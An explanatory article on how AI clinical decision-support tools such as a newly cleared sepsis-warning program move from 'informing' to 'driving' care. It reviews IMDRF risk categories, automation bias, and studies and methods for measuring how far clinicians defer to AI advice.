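# When an AI output labeled "inform" comes to drive clinical decisions

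## What does it mean for medical software to "inform" a decision rather than "drive" it?

Hospitals use software that reads a patient's data and gives clinicians an estimate, a warning or a recommendation. Device regulators sort this software by risk, based partly on the role its output is meant to play in a clinical decision. Software that "informs" a decision adds to what the clinician knows, while software that "drives" a decision steers what happens next and is ranked as higher risk. The same program can fall into either category depending on how its maker describes it, and a hospital may then use it in a way that doesn't match the description.

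Warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are an example of software output meant to inform a decision. Patients do better when clinicians catch sepsis early, but CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this is hard because fever and a fast heart rate are common in other conditions too. On April 30, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a Bayesian Health program that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. FDA (2026) reports that the software uses 115 items in a patient's electronic record, recalculates the risk within an hour of new data arriving, and shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag when the result passes a threshold. It covers adults in emergency departments and acute wards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. According to the labeling, clinicians should use the flag alongside their own assessment and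 laboratory data, and never as the "sole basis" for deciding that a patient has sepsis.

The validation study covered 7,732 hospital encounters (visits or admissions) at four hospitals. The software raised 1,895 flags, of which 221 (11.7 percent) were for patients with sepsis within the relevant 24-hour window. A hospital that treated every flagged patient for sepsis would mostly be treating people who did not have it, so someone has to assess each patient before deciding on treatment.

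Yet the flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it soon. When Bayesian Health (2026) announced the clearance, it said that patients with sepsis are 18 percent less likely to die in the hospital "when clinicians act on Bayesian's alerts in time", and that each hour of delayed treatment cuts survival by as much as 7.6 percent. Both figures come from the company's press release, but they show that the product is meant to get clinicians to act earlier than they otherwise would. Whether that counts as informing or driving depends on how those terms are defined.

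### Three levels, nine cells

The terms "inform" and "drive" come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. The IMDRF defines software as a medical device (SaMD) as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. The sepsis program fits this definition because it is a web application linked to the hospital's record system. The definition excludes software such as the code that runs an infusion pump's motor.

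IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually known as N12, proposed sorting SaMD by risk using two factors. One factor, which has three levels, is the significance of the software's information to the healthcare decision.

At the highest level, "treat or diagnose", the output leads to an immediate or near-term action. The software either provides therapy through another device or a drug, or diagnoses, screens for or detects a disease.

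At the middle level, "drive clinical management", the output guides the next diagnostic step or treatment. It may aid treatment by supporting the safe and effective use of a drug or device, or aid diagnosis, which expressly includes analysis that helps to "predict risk of a disease or condition". This level also covers triage and identifying early signs of disease.

At the lowest level, "inform clinical management", the output "will not trigger an immediate or near term action". It presents the clinician with options for treating, diagnosing, preventing or mitigating a condition, or gathers relevant clinical information in one place.

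The definition of "inform" depends on both what a program does and how people respond to its output. Anyone can check on the screen whether the program lists options or collects data, but inspecting the software can't show whether its output will trigger a prompt action, because that depends on what people do after reading it. A maker who classifies a product as "inform" is therefore predicting how clinicians will behave.

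The other factor is the state of the patient's condition. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious one, accuracy is still very important, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but a delay of a few hours does not normally change the outcome. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. The two factors give nine combinations, and the IMDRF assigns each to one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

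| State of the condition | Output informs | Output drives | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Sepsis belongs in the top row. If the maker describes its software as informing clinicians about sepsis, the software is in category II. If the maker describes it as driving their management of sepsis, it is in category III, and if the maker describes it as diagnosing sepsis, it is in category IV. The code, the accuracy and the words on the screen can be identical in all three cases. (These categories are separate from legal device classes. The FDA also puts sepsis software in a "Class II", but that is a class under US law, and the matching numeral is a coincidence.)

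Read literally, N12 points to "drive" for the sepsis flag, because the flag predicts risk and picks up early signs. The cautious wording on the label does not change this, because an output can be one input among several and still guide the next test or treatment, as an aid to diagnosis does. To reach category II, the maker would have to describe the same product as something closer to a display of relevant data, which would be a strained description.

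It would be conceivable, though, because the IMDRF's own examples are inconsistent. N12 puts a program that predicts the risk of colorectal cancer in high-risk people under "drive". For a program that predicts the risk of stroke or heart disease, the IMDRF cites the criterion for "inform" but justifies it by the detection of early signs, which is part of the definition of "drive". For a migraine risk score, it does the reverse, citing the criterion for "drive" but explaining that the output will not trigger near-term action. The example most similar to the sepsis flag is a program for elderly patients that uses data from wearable sensors to identify a racing heart or signs of respiratory infection and then tells caregivers. The IMDRF places it in category I, at the "inform" level, because it expects no prompt action to follow. It is hard to see why a caregiver who learns that a frail patient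 shows signs of infection would wait. If the drafters could not apply the distinction consistently to their own examples, makers with a commercial interest in the lower category will not find it hard to argue for "inform".

### The maker's statement and the user's reliance

Categorization starts from the software's intended use. N12 adopts an earlier definition of this term as "the objective intent of the manufacturer regarding the use of a product", as reflected in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information. The manufacturer summarizes that intent in a "definition statement", which gives the level of significance, the state of the condition and the software's core functions. The IMDRF's first categorization principle is that the category relies on an accurate and complete statement.

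Under another principle, a maker should work out the category again when it modifies the software in a way that alters the definition statement. If hospital staff begin to treat patients based on the flag, neither the software nor the statement has changed, so the category stays the same under these principles.

Section 4 of N12 lists sixteen influences on patient safety, including how far the user depends on the output and whether the user can detect an error in it. The IMDRF then narrows the list because a statement of intended use can identify only some of these influences. It groups those under the two factors and adds that aspects outside the factors "do not influence the determination of the category". Neither factor, as N12 defines it, includes a measure of how much users actually rely on the software.

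Makers and regulators can reasonably start by categorizing a product from the maker's written statement, without considering how much users rely on it. They need a category before the first hospital uses the product, when there is no evidence of reliance, and a single product may go to many hospitals with different habits. But neither reason justifies keeping to the statement once a hospital has a year of experience with the product.

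The table's rows, which group conditions by seriousness, partly account for this problem. In defining a critical condition, the IMDRF notes that time pressure "could affect the user's ability to reflect on the output information". For serious and non-serious conditions, it reasons that the slower pace gives users a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. So sepsis software gets a higher category partly because clinicians have little time to think over its output. This is a rough proxy because it infers the time available from the disease. Clinicians with too many patients may have no time to reflect even when the disease is slow, and those who do have time may have stopped checking.

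N12 addresses that last possibility later, in a section on the setting in which people use the software. The IMDRF warns there that wrong output may go unquestioned if the user lacks the necessary skill, or "becomes habituated and over-reliant on SaMD over time". It adds that new software sometimes changes clinical workflows in unexpected ways that harm patients. Among other remedies, it suggests being open about the algorithm's limits and paying attention to how clinicians really work. These are sensible points for makers, but none of them affects the nine cells.

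N12 bases the categories on how the maker says people should use the output, which is easy to miss. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, a web page that summarizes the framework, bases them on how the output "is used for healthcare decisions". The two descriptions give the same category when practice follows the label, which may be why the summary doesn't mention the difference.

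N12 is also not law. The IMDRF states that its framework is not a regulatory classification and that a category does not by itself imply any particular regulatory controls. The framework has influence through national rules, which have each aligned with it in their own way, according to *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Software Manufacturers*. That influence may be growing, since a December 2025 European Commission proposal would write "inform" and "drive" into the EU's classification rule for software. However, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, call the boundary between the two terms vague and expect inconsistent decisions.

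### What the 2025 supplement adds

IMDRF returned to the subject in January 2025 with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81). It leaves the N12 table in place and covers a wider range of products, including software inside hardware devices. Its main contribution is a much fuller list of what a maker should describe before anyone estimates the risk.

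Several features of the software bear on the difference between informing and driving. One is whether the output arrives early in a patient's care, as triage does, or late, just before the final decision. Another is whether the software supplements current practice or replaces part of it, and which later steps in the workflow depend on it. The IMDRF also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: software whose output a clinician merely considers, software that acts under supervision, software that acts alone only in certain cases, and software that acts with no human intervention. An appendix lists questions about these features. Does the user have enough time to review the basis for the output? Could frequent alerts make users insensitive to them? Is the output the only information needed to drive the next action? Does the software create a single point of failure, so that one error is enough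 to make the patient's care go wrong?

These questions bring out features of the sepsis flag that the nine cells do not show. The flag comes early, before anyone suspects sepsis, and can set off everything that follows. Clinicians have little time to review it, and with roughly eight false flags for every true one, they may well become insensitive to alerts. The software's degree of autonomy depends on whether a flag appears. If one does, a clinician decides what to do, which looks like the lowest degree. If the risk stays below the threshold, no clinician reviews the result. The program therefore resembles the IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy, in which software filters out normal findings by itself and sends only abnormal ones to a clinician. Staff can still suspect sepsis on their own, but when a patient does not look ill, the absence of a flag may mean that no one investigates further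 for the time being.

N81 contains a worked example with the same design. The software searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes, and presents those above a threshold to a clinician. The IMDRF rates most of the risks as low because the matter is not urgent, clinicians have time to review the data, and routine care offers other chances to catch the condition. It also rightly observes that clinicians will not hear about patients below the threshold. But it infers how the software will influence clinicians from what the maker intends. It says the software "is intended to augment and aid", and that this "suggests the output may not be the sole influence" on the clinician's decision. That inference may well hold for an unhurried check in primary care, but the maker's intention is no reason to expect it to hold in a crowded emergency department.

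N81 adds detail, but it still begins with intended use and defines the term as N12 does. Its template for an intended use statement ends with a blank where the maker describes how the output contributes to the final decision. The IMDRF writes that two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use "are distinct devices". By that logic, a hospital that moves the software into a new context is using a different device, which no one has described.

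N81 gives overreliance less attention than one might expect. None of its five appendices names overreliance or automation bias as a hazard. The questions about review time and single points of failure are related to it, but the one about alert fatigue concerns the opposite problem, in which users ignore the software. N81 cautions in its last appendix that a trained user does not always mean lower risk, but the reason it gives is that different groups of users need different explanations.

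The FDA's order creating the legal class for sepsis software lists overreliance on the device as a risk to health (FDA, 2024). To address that risk, the order requires an assessment of whether users can operate the device and interpret its results correctly, sets requirements for the labeling, and requires the interface to show what users need to interpret the output. The labeling must state that clinicians should not use the output as the sole basis for finding sepsis. Because every maker of this type of software must include that statement, its presence on the Bayesian Health label is not evidence of how clinicians treat the flag.

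### Automation bias and role drift

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion. For example, a doctor might start treatment for sepsis because the sepsis program flagged the patient, even though the examination pointed to another cause for the fever. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no suggestion appeared. The program could lead to these errors too, since 48 of the 233 encounters with sepsis in the validation study published by the FDA had no flag within 24 hours of onset.

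Automation bias concerns a person's judgment, so a separate term is useful for the software's role in a hospital's work. The labeled role is the part in a decision that the maker's statements assign to the software, and the role in use is the part its output actually plays at a given site. Role drift is a change in the role in use, away from the labeled role, while the label stays the same. Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis score labeled "inform" as one more thing for doctors to weigh. A year later, the nurses order blood tests whenever the score is high, and the doctors have stopped asking why. The score now drives the next diagnostic step, though it is still labeled "inform."

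Automation bias can cause role drift, but drift does not require it. The hospital's management may have ordered the tests deliberately, and the order may be good medicine if the score finds cases that the staff would miss. Drift can also reduce an output's role. Bayesian Health says that clinicians tune out older sepsis monitors because they fire constantly, and an alert that everyone dismisses plays a smaller part than its label indicates. If the label and the role differ from the first day, the problem is a wrong label rather than drift. An "inform" label on software that predicts sepsis could be called wrong before any clinician has seen the output, because N12 lists risk prediction under "drive".

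## How can one tell that advice has become the decision?

When nurses order blood tests every time a sepsis score is high, the score seems to "drive" care. But "drive" can mean several things, and evidence that the score drives care in one sense may not show that it does in another.

Saying that an output drives a decision can mean that the output prompts someone to act soon after it appears. The IMDRF's definition of "inform" depends on whether this happens. It can also mean that the clinician gives the output more weight than the examination or the laboratory results, which US law calls "rely primarily". Or it can mean that the decision would have been different without the output.

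One of these meanings can easily apply without the other. A doctor who has stopped examining patients and copies the flag relies mainly on it, but the flag doesn't change the treatment of any patient whom the doctor would have treated the same way after an examination. If a colleague weighs ten facts and uses a risk score to settle close calls, the score changes some decisions even though the colleague doesn't rely mainly on it.

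Prompts can also fail to make a difference. In a trial summarized in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Scott and colleagues switched on a visible septic-shock alert at different sites in random order. The early treatment rate was 39.0 percent with the alert and 38.9 percent without it. Anyone watching a site with the alert on would have seen clinicians treat many patients promptly, and might well have credited the alert.

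The answer also depends on which decision one examines. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care with a sepsis flag and a message to the pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it, but the rate of antibiotic use did not differ. The flag and message apparently changed only when patients got antibiotics, which is still a considerable role because hours matter in sepsis.

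Of the three meanings, a hospital can most directly test whether the advice made a difference. Nobody can observe a clinician's reasoning to see whether they relied on the advice, and a clinician who acts after an alert may have done the same without it.

### Why a high rate of agreement proves little

A hospital can easily count how often its clinicians' decisions match the software's advice. A rate of 90 percent could mean that the clinicians defer to the software, or only that both are good at the task. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the clinician is right with probability *p*, the software is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If each is right 90 percent of the time, they agree on 82 percent of patients even if the clinician never sees the advice. The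 real figure would often be higher, because confusing signs tend to make both wrong about the same patients.

Decisions can often match a tool's recommendation even when the decision-maker hasn't seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a trial in an American court, where a judge deciding on bail saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when it was shown and about 70 percent of the time when it was withheld. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5 percentage points, which no one could have learned from the 75.5 percent figure alone.

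The same point holds for two imaginary hospitals that use the same sepsis software. At each, the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. Clinicians at the independent hospital ignore its advice. Clinicians at the deferring hospital are somewhat less skilled and often defer to it.

| Number of patients | Independent hospital | Deferring hospital, before advice | Deferring hospital, after advice |
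|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right, of the 900 on whom the software is right | 880 | 810 | 850 |
| Clinicians right, of the 100 on whom the software is wrong | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Clinicians agree with the software, of 1,000 | 900 | 830 | 900 |
| Clinicians right, of 1,000 | 960 | 890 | 900 |

Both hospitals have 90 percent agreement between clinicians and the software. At the independent hospital, the software has no influence. At the deferring hospital, clinicians alone would have been right on 80 of the 100 patients the software gets wrong, but after seeing its advice they are right on only 50, a loss of 37.5 percent of their correct judgments. The agreement rate does not reveal this loss because it does not separate correct agreement, which is most of the agreement at the independent hospital, from the shared errors that make up part of it at the deferring hospital.

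### Measures that separate deference from agreement

Researchers have developed measures of "appropriate reliance", the ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a person makes a decision, sees the advice, then decides again. The measure excludes every case in which the first decision matches the advice. If a doctor already suspects sepsis, the software flags sepsis and the doctor treats for sepsis, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the software.

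Let *H* be the clinician's first judgment, *A* the software's advice and *D* the final decision. Three proportions then describe what the advice does:

- The share of correct judgments abandoned after wrong advice is P(*D* wrong | *H* right, *A* wrong). At the deferring hospital it is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. Schemmer and colleagues report the complement, 62.5 percent here, as "relative self-reliance".
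- The share of wrong judgments corrected after right advice is P(*D* right | *H* wrong, *A* right), which they call "relative AI reliance". The deferring clinicians were at first wrong on 90 of the 900 patients whom the software got right, and the advice corrected 40 of those judgments, so the share is 40/90, or 44 percent.
- The override rate given wrong advice is P(*D* ≠ *A* | *A* wrong). The deferring clinicians depart from the software on 50 of the 100 patients it gets wrong, so the rate is 50 percent.

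(The figures assume that no one drops a judgment that the advice has just confirmed.)

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect because a hospital can calculate it without knowing anyone's first judgment. However, it does not separate deference from the clinicians' own errors. The deferring clinicians fail to override the software on 50 of the 100 patients, but they would have missed 20 of those 50 on their own. Their 50 percent override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that, unaided, they would have differed from the software on 80 percent of the patients.

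Abandoned and corrected judgments should also be measured separately because they can cancel out. The deferring hospital corrects 40 wrong judgments and abandons 30 correct ones, so the advice makes it slightly more accurate overall. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked online participants to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was wrong on half of those shown. Among participants who received advice without explanations, accuracy fell only slightly, from 55.5 to 53.9 percent. Yet they abandoned 28 percent of their correct judgments when the advice was wrong and corrected 30 percent of their wrong ones when it was right.

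A single score for appropriate reliance doesn't show how often people override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent). The paper rightly warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

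These measures are not yet routine even in research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, all chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Eight still reported simple agreement rates as well, and 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, so the findings may not carry over to clinicians. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also points out that research of this kind usually treats reliance as accepting or rejecting an output. That works for a sepsis flag but poorly for several paragraphs of text, of which a doctor may use one sentence.

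### When is it a mistake to follow wrong advice?

The proportions above measure each decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes this from judging the strategy behind the decision. If software is usually right and a doctor has no good reason to doubt it for a particular patient, following it may be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as P(*D* = *A* | *A* ≠ *H*), the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. It classes a person as over-relying if their level is higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information, and as under-relying if it is lower.

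At the deferring hospital, clinicians and software initially disagree on 170 patients, and the clinicians switch to the software's answer on 70 of them, so their reliance level is 41 percent. The software is right on 90 of the 170. If nothing in the patients' records showed which 90, the best policy would be to follow the software every time. The clinicians would then be under-relying, even though they abandoned more than a third of their correct judgments when the advice was wrong. Guo and colleagues describe this kind of contradiction in earlier research. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice.

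Suppose instead that a perfect reader of the records could always tell whether the software or the clinicians were right. That reader would follow the software on 90 of the 170 patients and be right on 980 of the 1,000, while the clinicians are right on 900. To explain the gap of 80, Guo and colleagues consider an ideal decision-maker who follows the software as often as the clinicians do, on 70 patients, but always on the right ones. That decision-maker would be right on 960. So 20 of the clinicians' 80 extra errors come from following the software too seldom ("reliance loss"), and 60 come from following it on the wrong patients ("discrimination loss"). The clinicians' main problem is that they can't tell when the software is wrong, and telling them to trust it less would not solve that.

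The calculation counts every error equally, but a hospital would need to weight them differently, since missing a case of sepsis usually does more harm than an unnecessary blood test. Guo and colleagues' framework allows for this. Later work addresses how much an output could help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of what an AI adds to the information people already have, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates a signal's value under ideal use from the value people get from it in practice. If an output adds nothing to what clinicians know and already use well, they gain nothing by changing their decisions to match it.

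### Withholding the output at random

On a ward, clinicians rarely write down their judgment before they see the software's output. A hospital could ask them to do so for a sample of patients, but a doctor who has just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than usual. The alternative is to compare groups of patients. If the software calculates its output for every patient but shows it to clinicians only for a randomly chosen group, the decisions in the other group show what clinicians would have done without it.

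In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 situations at two Swedish ambulance centers over almost four years. In each, several low-priority patients were waiting when one ambulance became free. Software ranked the patients by risk. In a random half of cases, the dispatcher saw a mark next to the patient at highest risk. In the other half, the software stored the scores without showing them. Either way, the dispatcher was to confer with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose any patient, so the mark was formally one consideration among several.

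Dispatchers chose the software's top patient in 54.0 percent of cases when they could not see the mark, and in 80.9 percent when they could. The gap of about 27 percentage points is a minimum estimate of the share of choices the display changed, since changes away from the top patient would partly offset changes toward it. The median time between comparing the patients and sending the ambulance fell from 202 to 96 seconds. By the third meaning of "drive", the mark drove a good share of these decisions.

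The influence seems to have helped. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs that crews measured later, in 68.3 percent of cases with the mark and 62.5 percent without it, a barely statistically significant difference. Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have reached 72.2 percent by always following the software. The mark was red when the software's confidence was high and orange when it was low. The software's top choice was the sickest patient in 78.5 percent of red cases and 67.4 percent of orange ones, but dispatchers accepted it at nearly the same rate in both, 81.7 percent for red and 80.3 percent for orange.

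The method assumes that chance decides who sees the output. In Sweden, some dispatchers seem to have repeated the comparison when the mark did not appear, which left more cases in the group with the mark. If they did, that is a hint of how much they wanted the mark. The method also assumes that clinicians do not apply lessons from visible outputs to cases where the output is hidden. Spangler and colleagues looked for improvement over time in the group without the mark and found none.

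Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that showing the output affects the patient only through the clinician's decision. Under this assumption, their design helps with the selective labels problem, which arises because once a doctor has given antibiotics, no one can observe what would have happened without them. Randomly withholding the output lets researchers estimate the difference in error rates between clinicians with and without the software, even when neither rate can be known by itself.

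The method cannot identify the individual patients whose care changed. It may also understate a long-standing dependence. If staff have lost the habit of looking for sepsis themselves, hiding the flag shows how they decide without help now, not how they decided before the software arrived. To detect role drift, a hospital would have to repeat the comparison over time, preferably starting on the day of installation. The Swedish dispatchers' willingness to follow the mark showed no clear trend.

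### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Some hospitals will not want to hide a warning from anyone. If their software sends an alert whenever a score reaches a fixed value, such as 65, they can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients at or just above that value with patients just below it. A patient who scores 65 is much like one who scores 64, so a sudden jump in what clinicians do at 65 is probably due to the alert.

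Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied software at Stanford Hospital that scored patients' risk of getting worse from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At 65, it alerted the nurse and physician and told them to meet and go through a checklist, but did not require any particular treatment. The researchers took about 960 patients within seven points of the threshold, fitted one line to the outcomes of those below 65 and another to the outcomes of those above it, and measured the gap between the lines at 65. Emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, combined, were 10.4 percentage points less common on the alert side. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points.

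This comparison is valid only if nobody manipulates the score and patients on the two sides are otherwise alike. Gallo and colleagues found no suspicious bunching of scores around 65 and no jump in age or other illnesses. They also ran the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated silently, and found no significant gap in that group.

The result applies only to patients near the threshold. Those with very high scores may look so ill that the alert is redundant. The result also reflects the combined effect of the alert, the meeting and the checklist, so it can't show the effect of the score alone. And if clinicians can see the score at all times, it may influence them on both sides of the threshold, and the comparison will miss that influence. Gallo and colleagues measured what happened to patients, but a hospital could use the same method to study its software's effect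 on decisions, such as whether a clinician ordered blood tests.

### Logging reviews and overrides

The easiest method is to record how long clinicians look at an output and whether they follow it. Such logs cover every patient for whom an output appears, but they don't show what care would have been like without the software. At the Swedish centers, a log would have shown 81 percent acceptance and a median time of 96 seconds. Only the cases with hidden scores show that acceptance would otherwise have been 54 percent and the time twice as long. Logs are also hard to interpret, since a short review may mean that the clinician deferred or that the case was obvious. Someone has to establish the right answer before an override can be classed as a good catch or a mistake.

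*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compares the alerts that clinicians acted on with those they did not, among 2,906 hospital patients who triggered an alert. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4 percent of these patients within 24 hours, and cardiac arrest was about half as common in that group (1.06 against 2.07 percent). The study adjusts for known differences between the groups, but clinicians chose whom to reassess, perhaps for reasons that no database records. They might also have reassessed many of the same patients without an alert, so the comparison does not show how often the alert drove the decision.

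Logs also leave out patients who never triggered an alert, so errors of omission don't show up in them. They are more useful for detecting change. If review times at a hospital fall by half over a year while the software and the mix of patients stay the same, the hospital has good reason to withhold the output for a random sample of cases and see what clinicians decide without it.

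## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Hospital logs rarely show which advice was wrong, so researchers run experiments in which they plant errors or choose cases with known answers. Their results differ widely. In a 2026 study of ear disease, clinicians gave up about 30 percent of their correct diagnoses when software contradicted them. In an older mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when a supposed AI made the right suggestion, and 20 percent of the time when it made a wrong one. In other studies, clinicians ignored advice that would have helped them.

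### Planted errors and false labels

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians working in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, conventional sources, or both. Half of the physicians got error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

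In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

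These averages probably understate how much a wrong answer affects someone who reads it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the model could not mislead the rest. Half of the cases in the flawed group also contained no planted error.

However, the trial had no group that worked without advice, so it only compares bad advice with good. Good advice might supply a diagnosis that a physician would have missed alone, while bad advice would leave the physician as wrong as before. Some of the 14 points must therefore reflect missing help rather than physicians abandoning a correct judgment, but the trial can't show how many. Everyone took the 20-hour AI course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough to make bad advice harmless.

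Doctors on a ward see how their patients fare, and might learn from this when to distrust a tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested that idea in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

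The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and only 56 percent of the others. Out of 30 patients, that is about ten fewer treated and about five fewer recoveries. Afterward the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 50 for both groups. On average, they overrated it for the "highly sensitive" patients, at 69.5, but were about right for the patients they had undertreated, at 51.

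In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when both ratings should have been zero. The labels explain the gap between the ratings, but not why both were so high. People tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, even when no AI is involved.

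Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and had been trained to follow established classifications. This is a good defense of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of their final ratings, because by then they had watched treated patients with both labels recover at the same rate.

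### Judgments before and after the advice

Studies that ask clinicians for an answer before and after the advice show more directly what the advice changes. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and asked four multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the physicians read a response from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could revise their answer. Average accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black female patient.

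The researchers planted no errors, so the study shows only that physicians will change their minds because of a model. One question suggests how they might have fared with worse advice. At first, only 12 percent gave the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin, while 62 percent chose a stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If the physicians had received that advice, it would have matched the wrong answer most of them had already chosen.

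In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor. The specialists first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing.

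In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7 percent), a correct answer became wrong after wrong advice, and in 29, a wrong answer became correct after correct advice. The AI still helped on average, because estimates moved closer to the true percentage even when they did not cross the 25 percent line. Rosbach and colleagues note that the 7 percent rate is consistent with the 6 to 11 percent that Goddard and colleagues reported in a 2012 review of older decision support. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26 percent more likely.

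The 7 percent is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. In those cases, the specialist could not have abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice. The share of correct judgments that specialists abandoned when the AI was wrong must therefore be higher, perhaps much higher. But the study's design may also overstate the AI's influence. Specialists judge these percentages by eye and might well give a different answer two weeks later without any AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

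*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, allows a better estimate. It covers 1,300 assessments of images from inside the ear. Clinicians first disagreed with the software in 499 assessments, then accepted its recommendation in 395 of those, and 379 of the 395 ended with the right diagnosis. Overall, after seeing the software's output, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones.

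Clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 46 times, but only 13 of those changes came after the software had contradicted them. In the other 33, the software had agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis, so deference can't explain the change. The published counts imply that clinicians kept a correct diagnosis against the software's advice between 28 and 33 times, so they gave way in roughly 30 percent of the cases in which they were right and the software was wrong. Their deference caused few errors because the software rarely contradicted a correct diagnosis, but the same clinicians would have made many more with a worse tool.

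Researchers can also hide the advice at random, as in the Swedish ambulance study. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients. An AI listened to each conversation and generated possible diagnoses, which the doctors saw in 140 of the consultations. When doctors could see the AI's main suggestion and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent).

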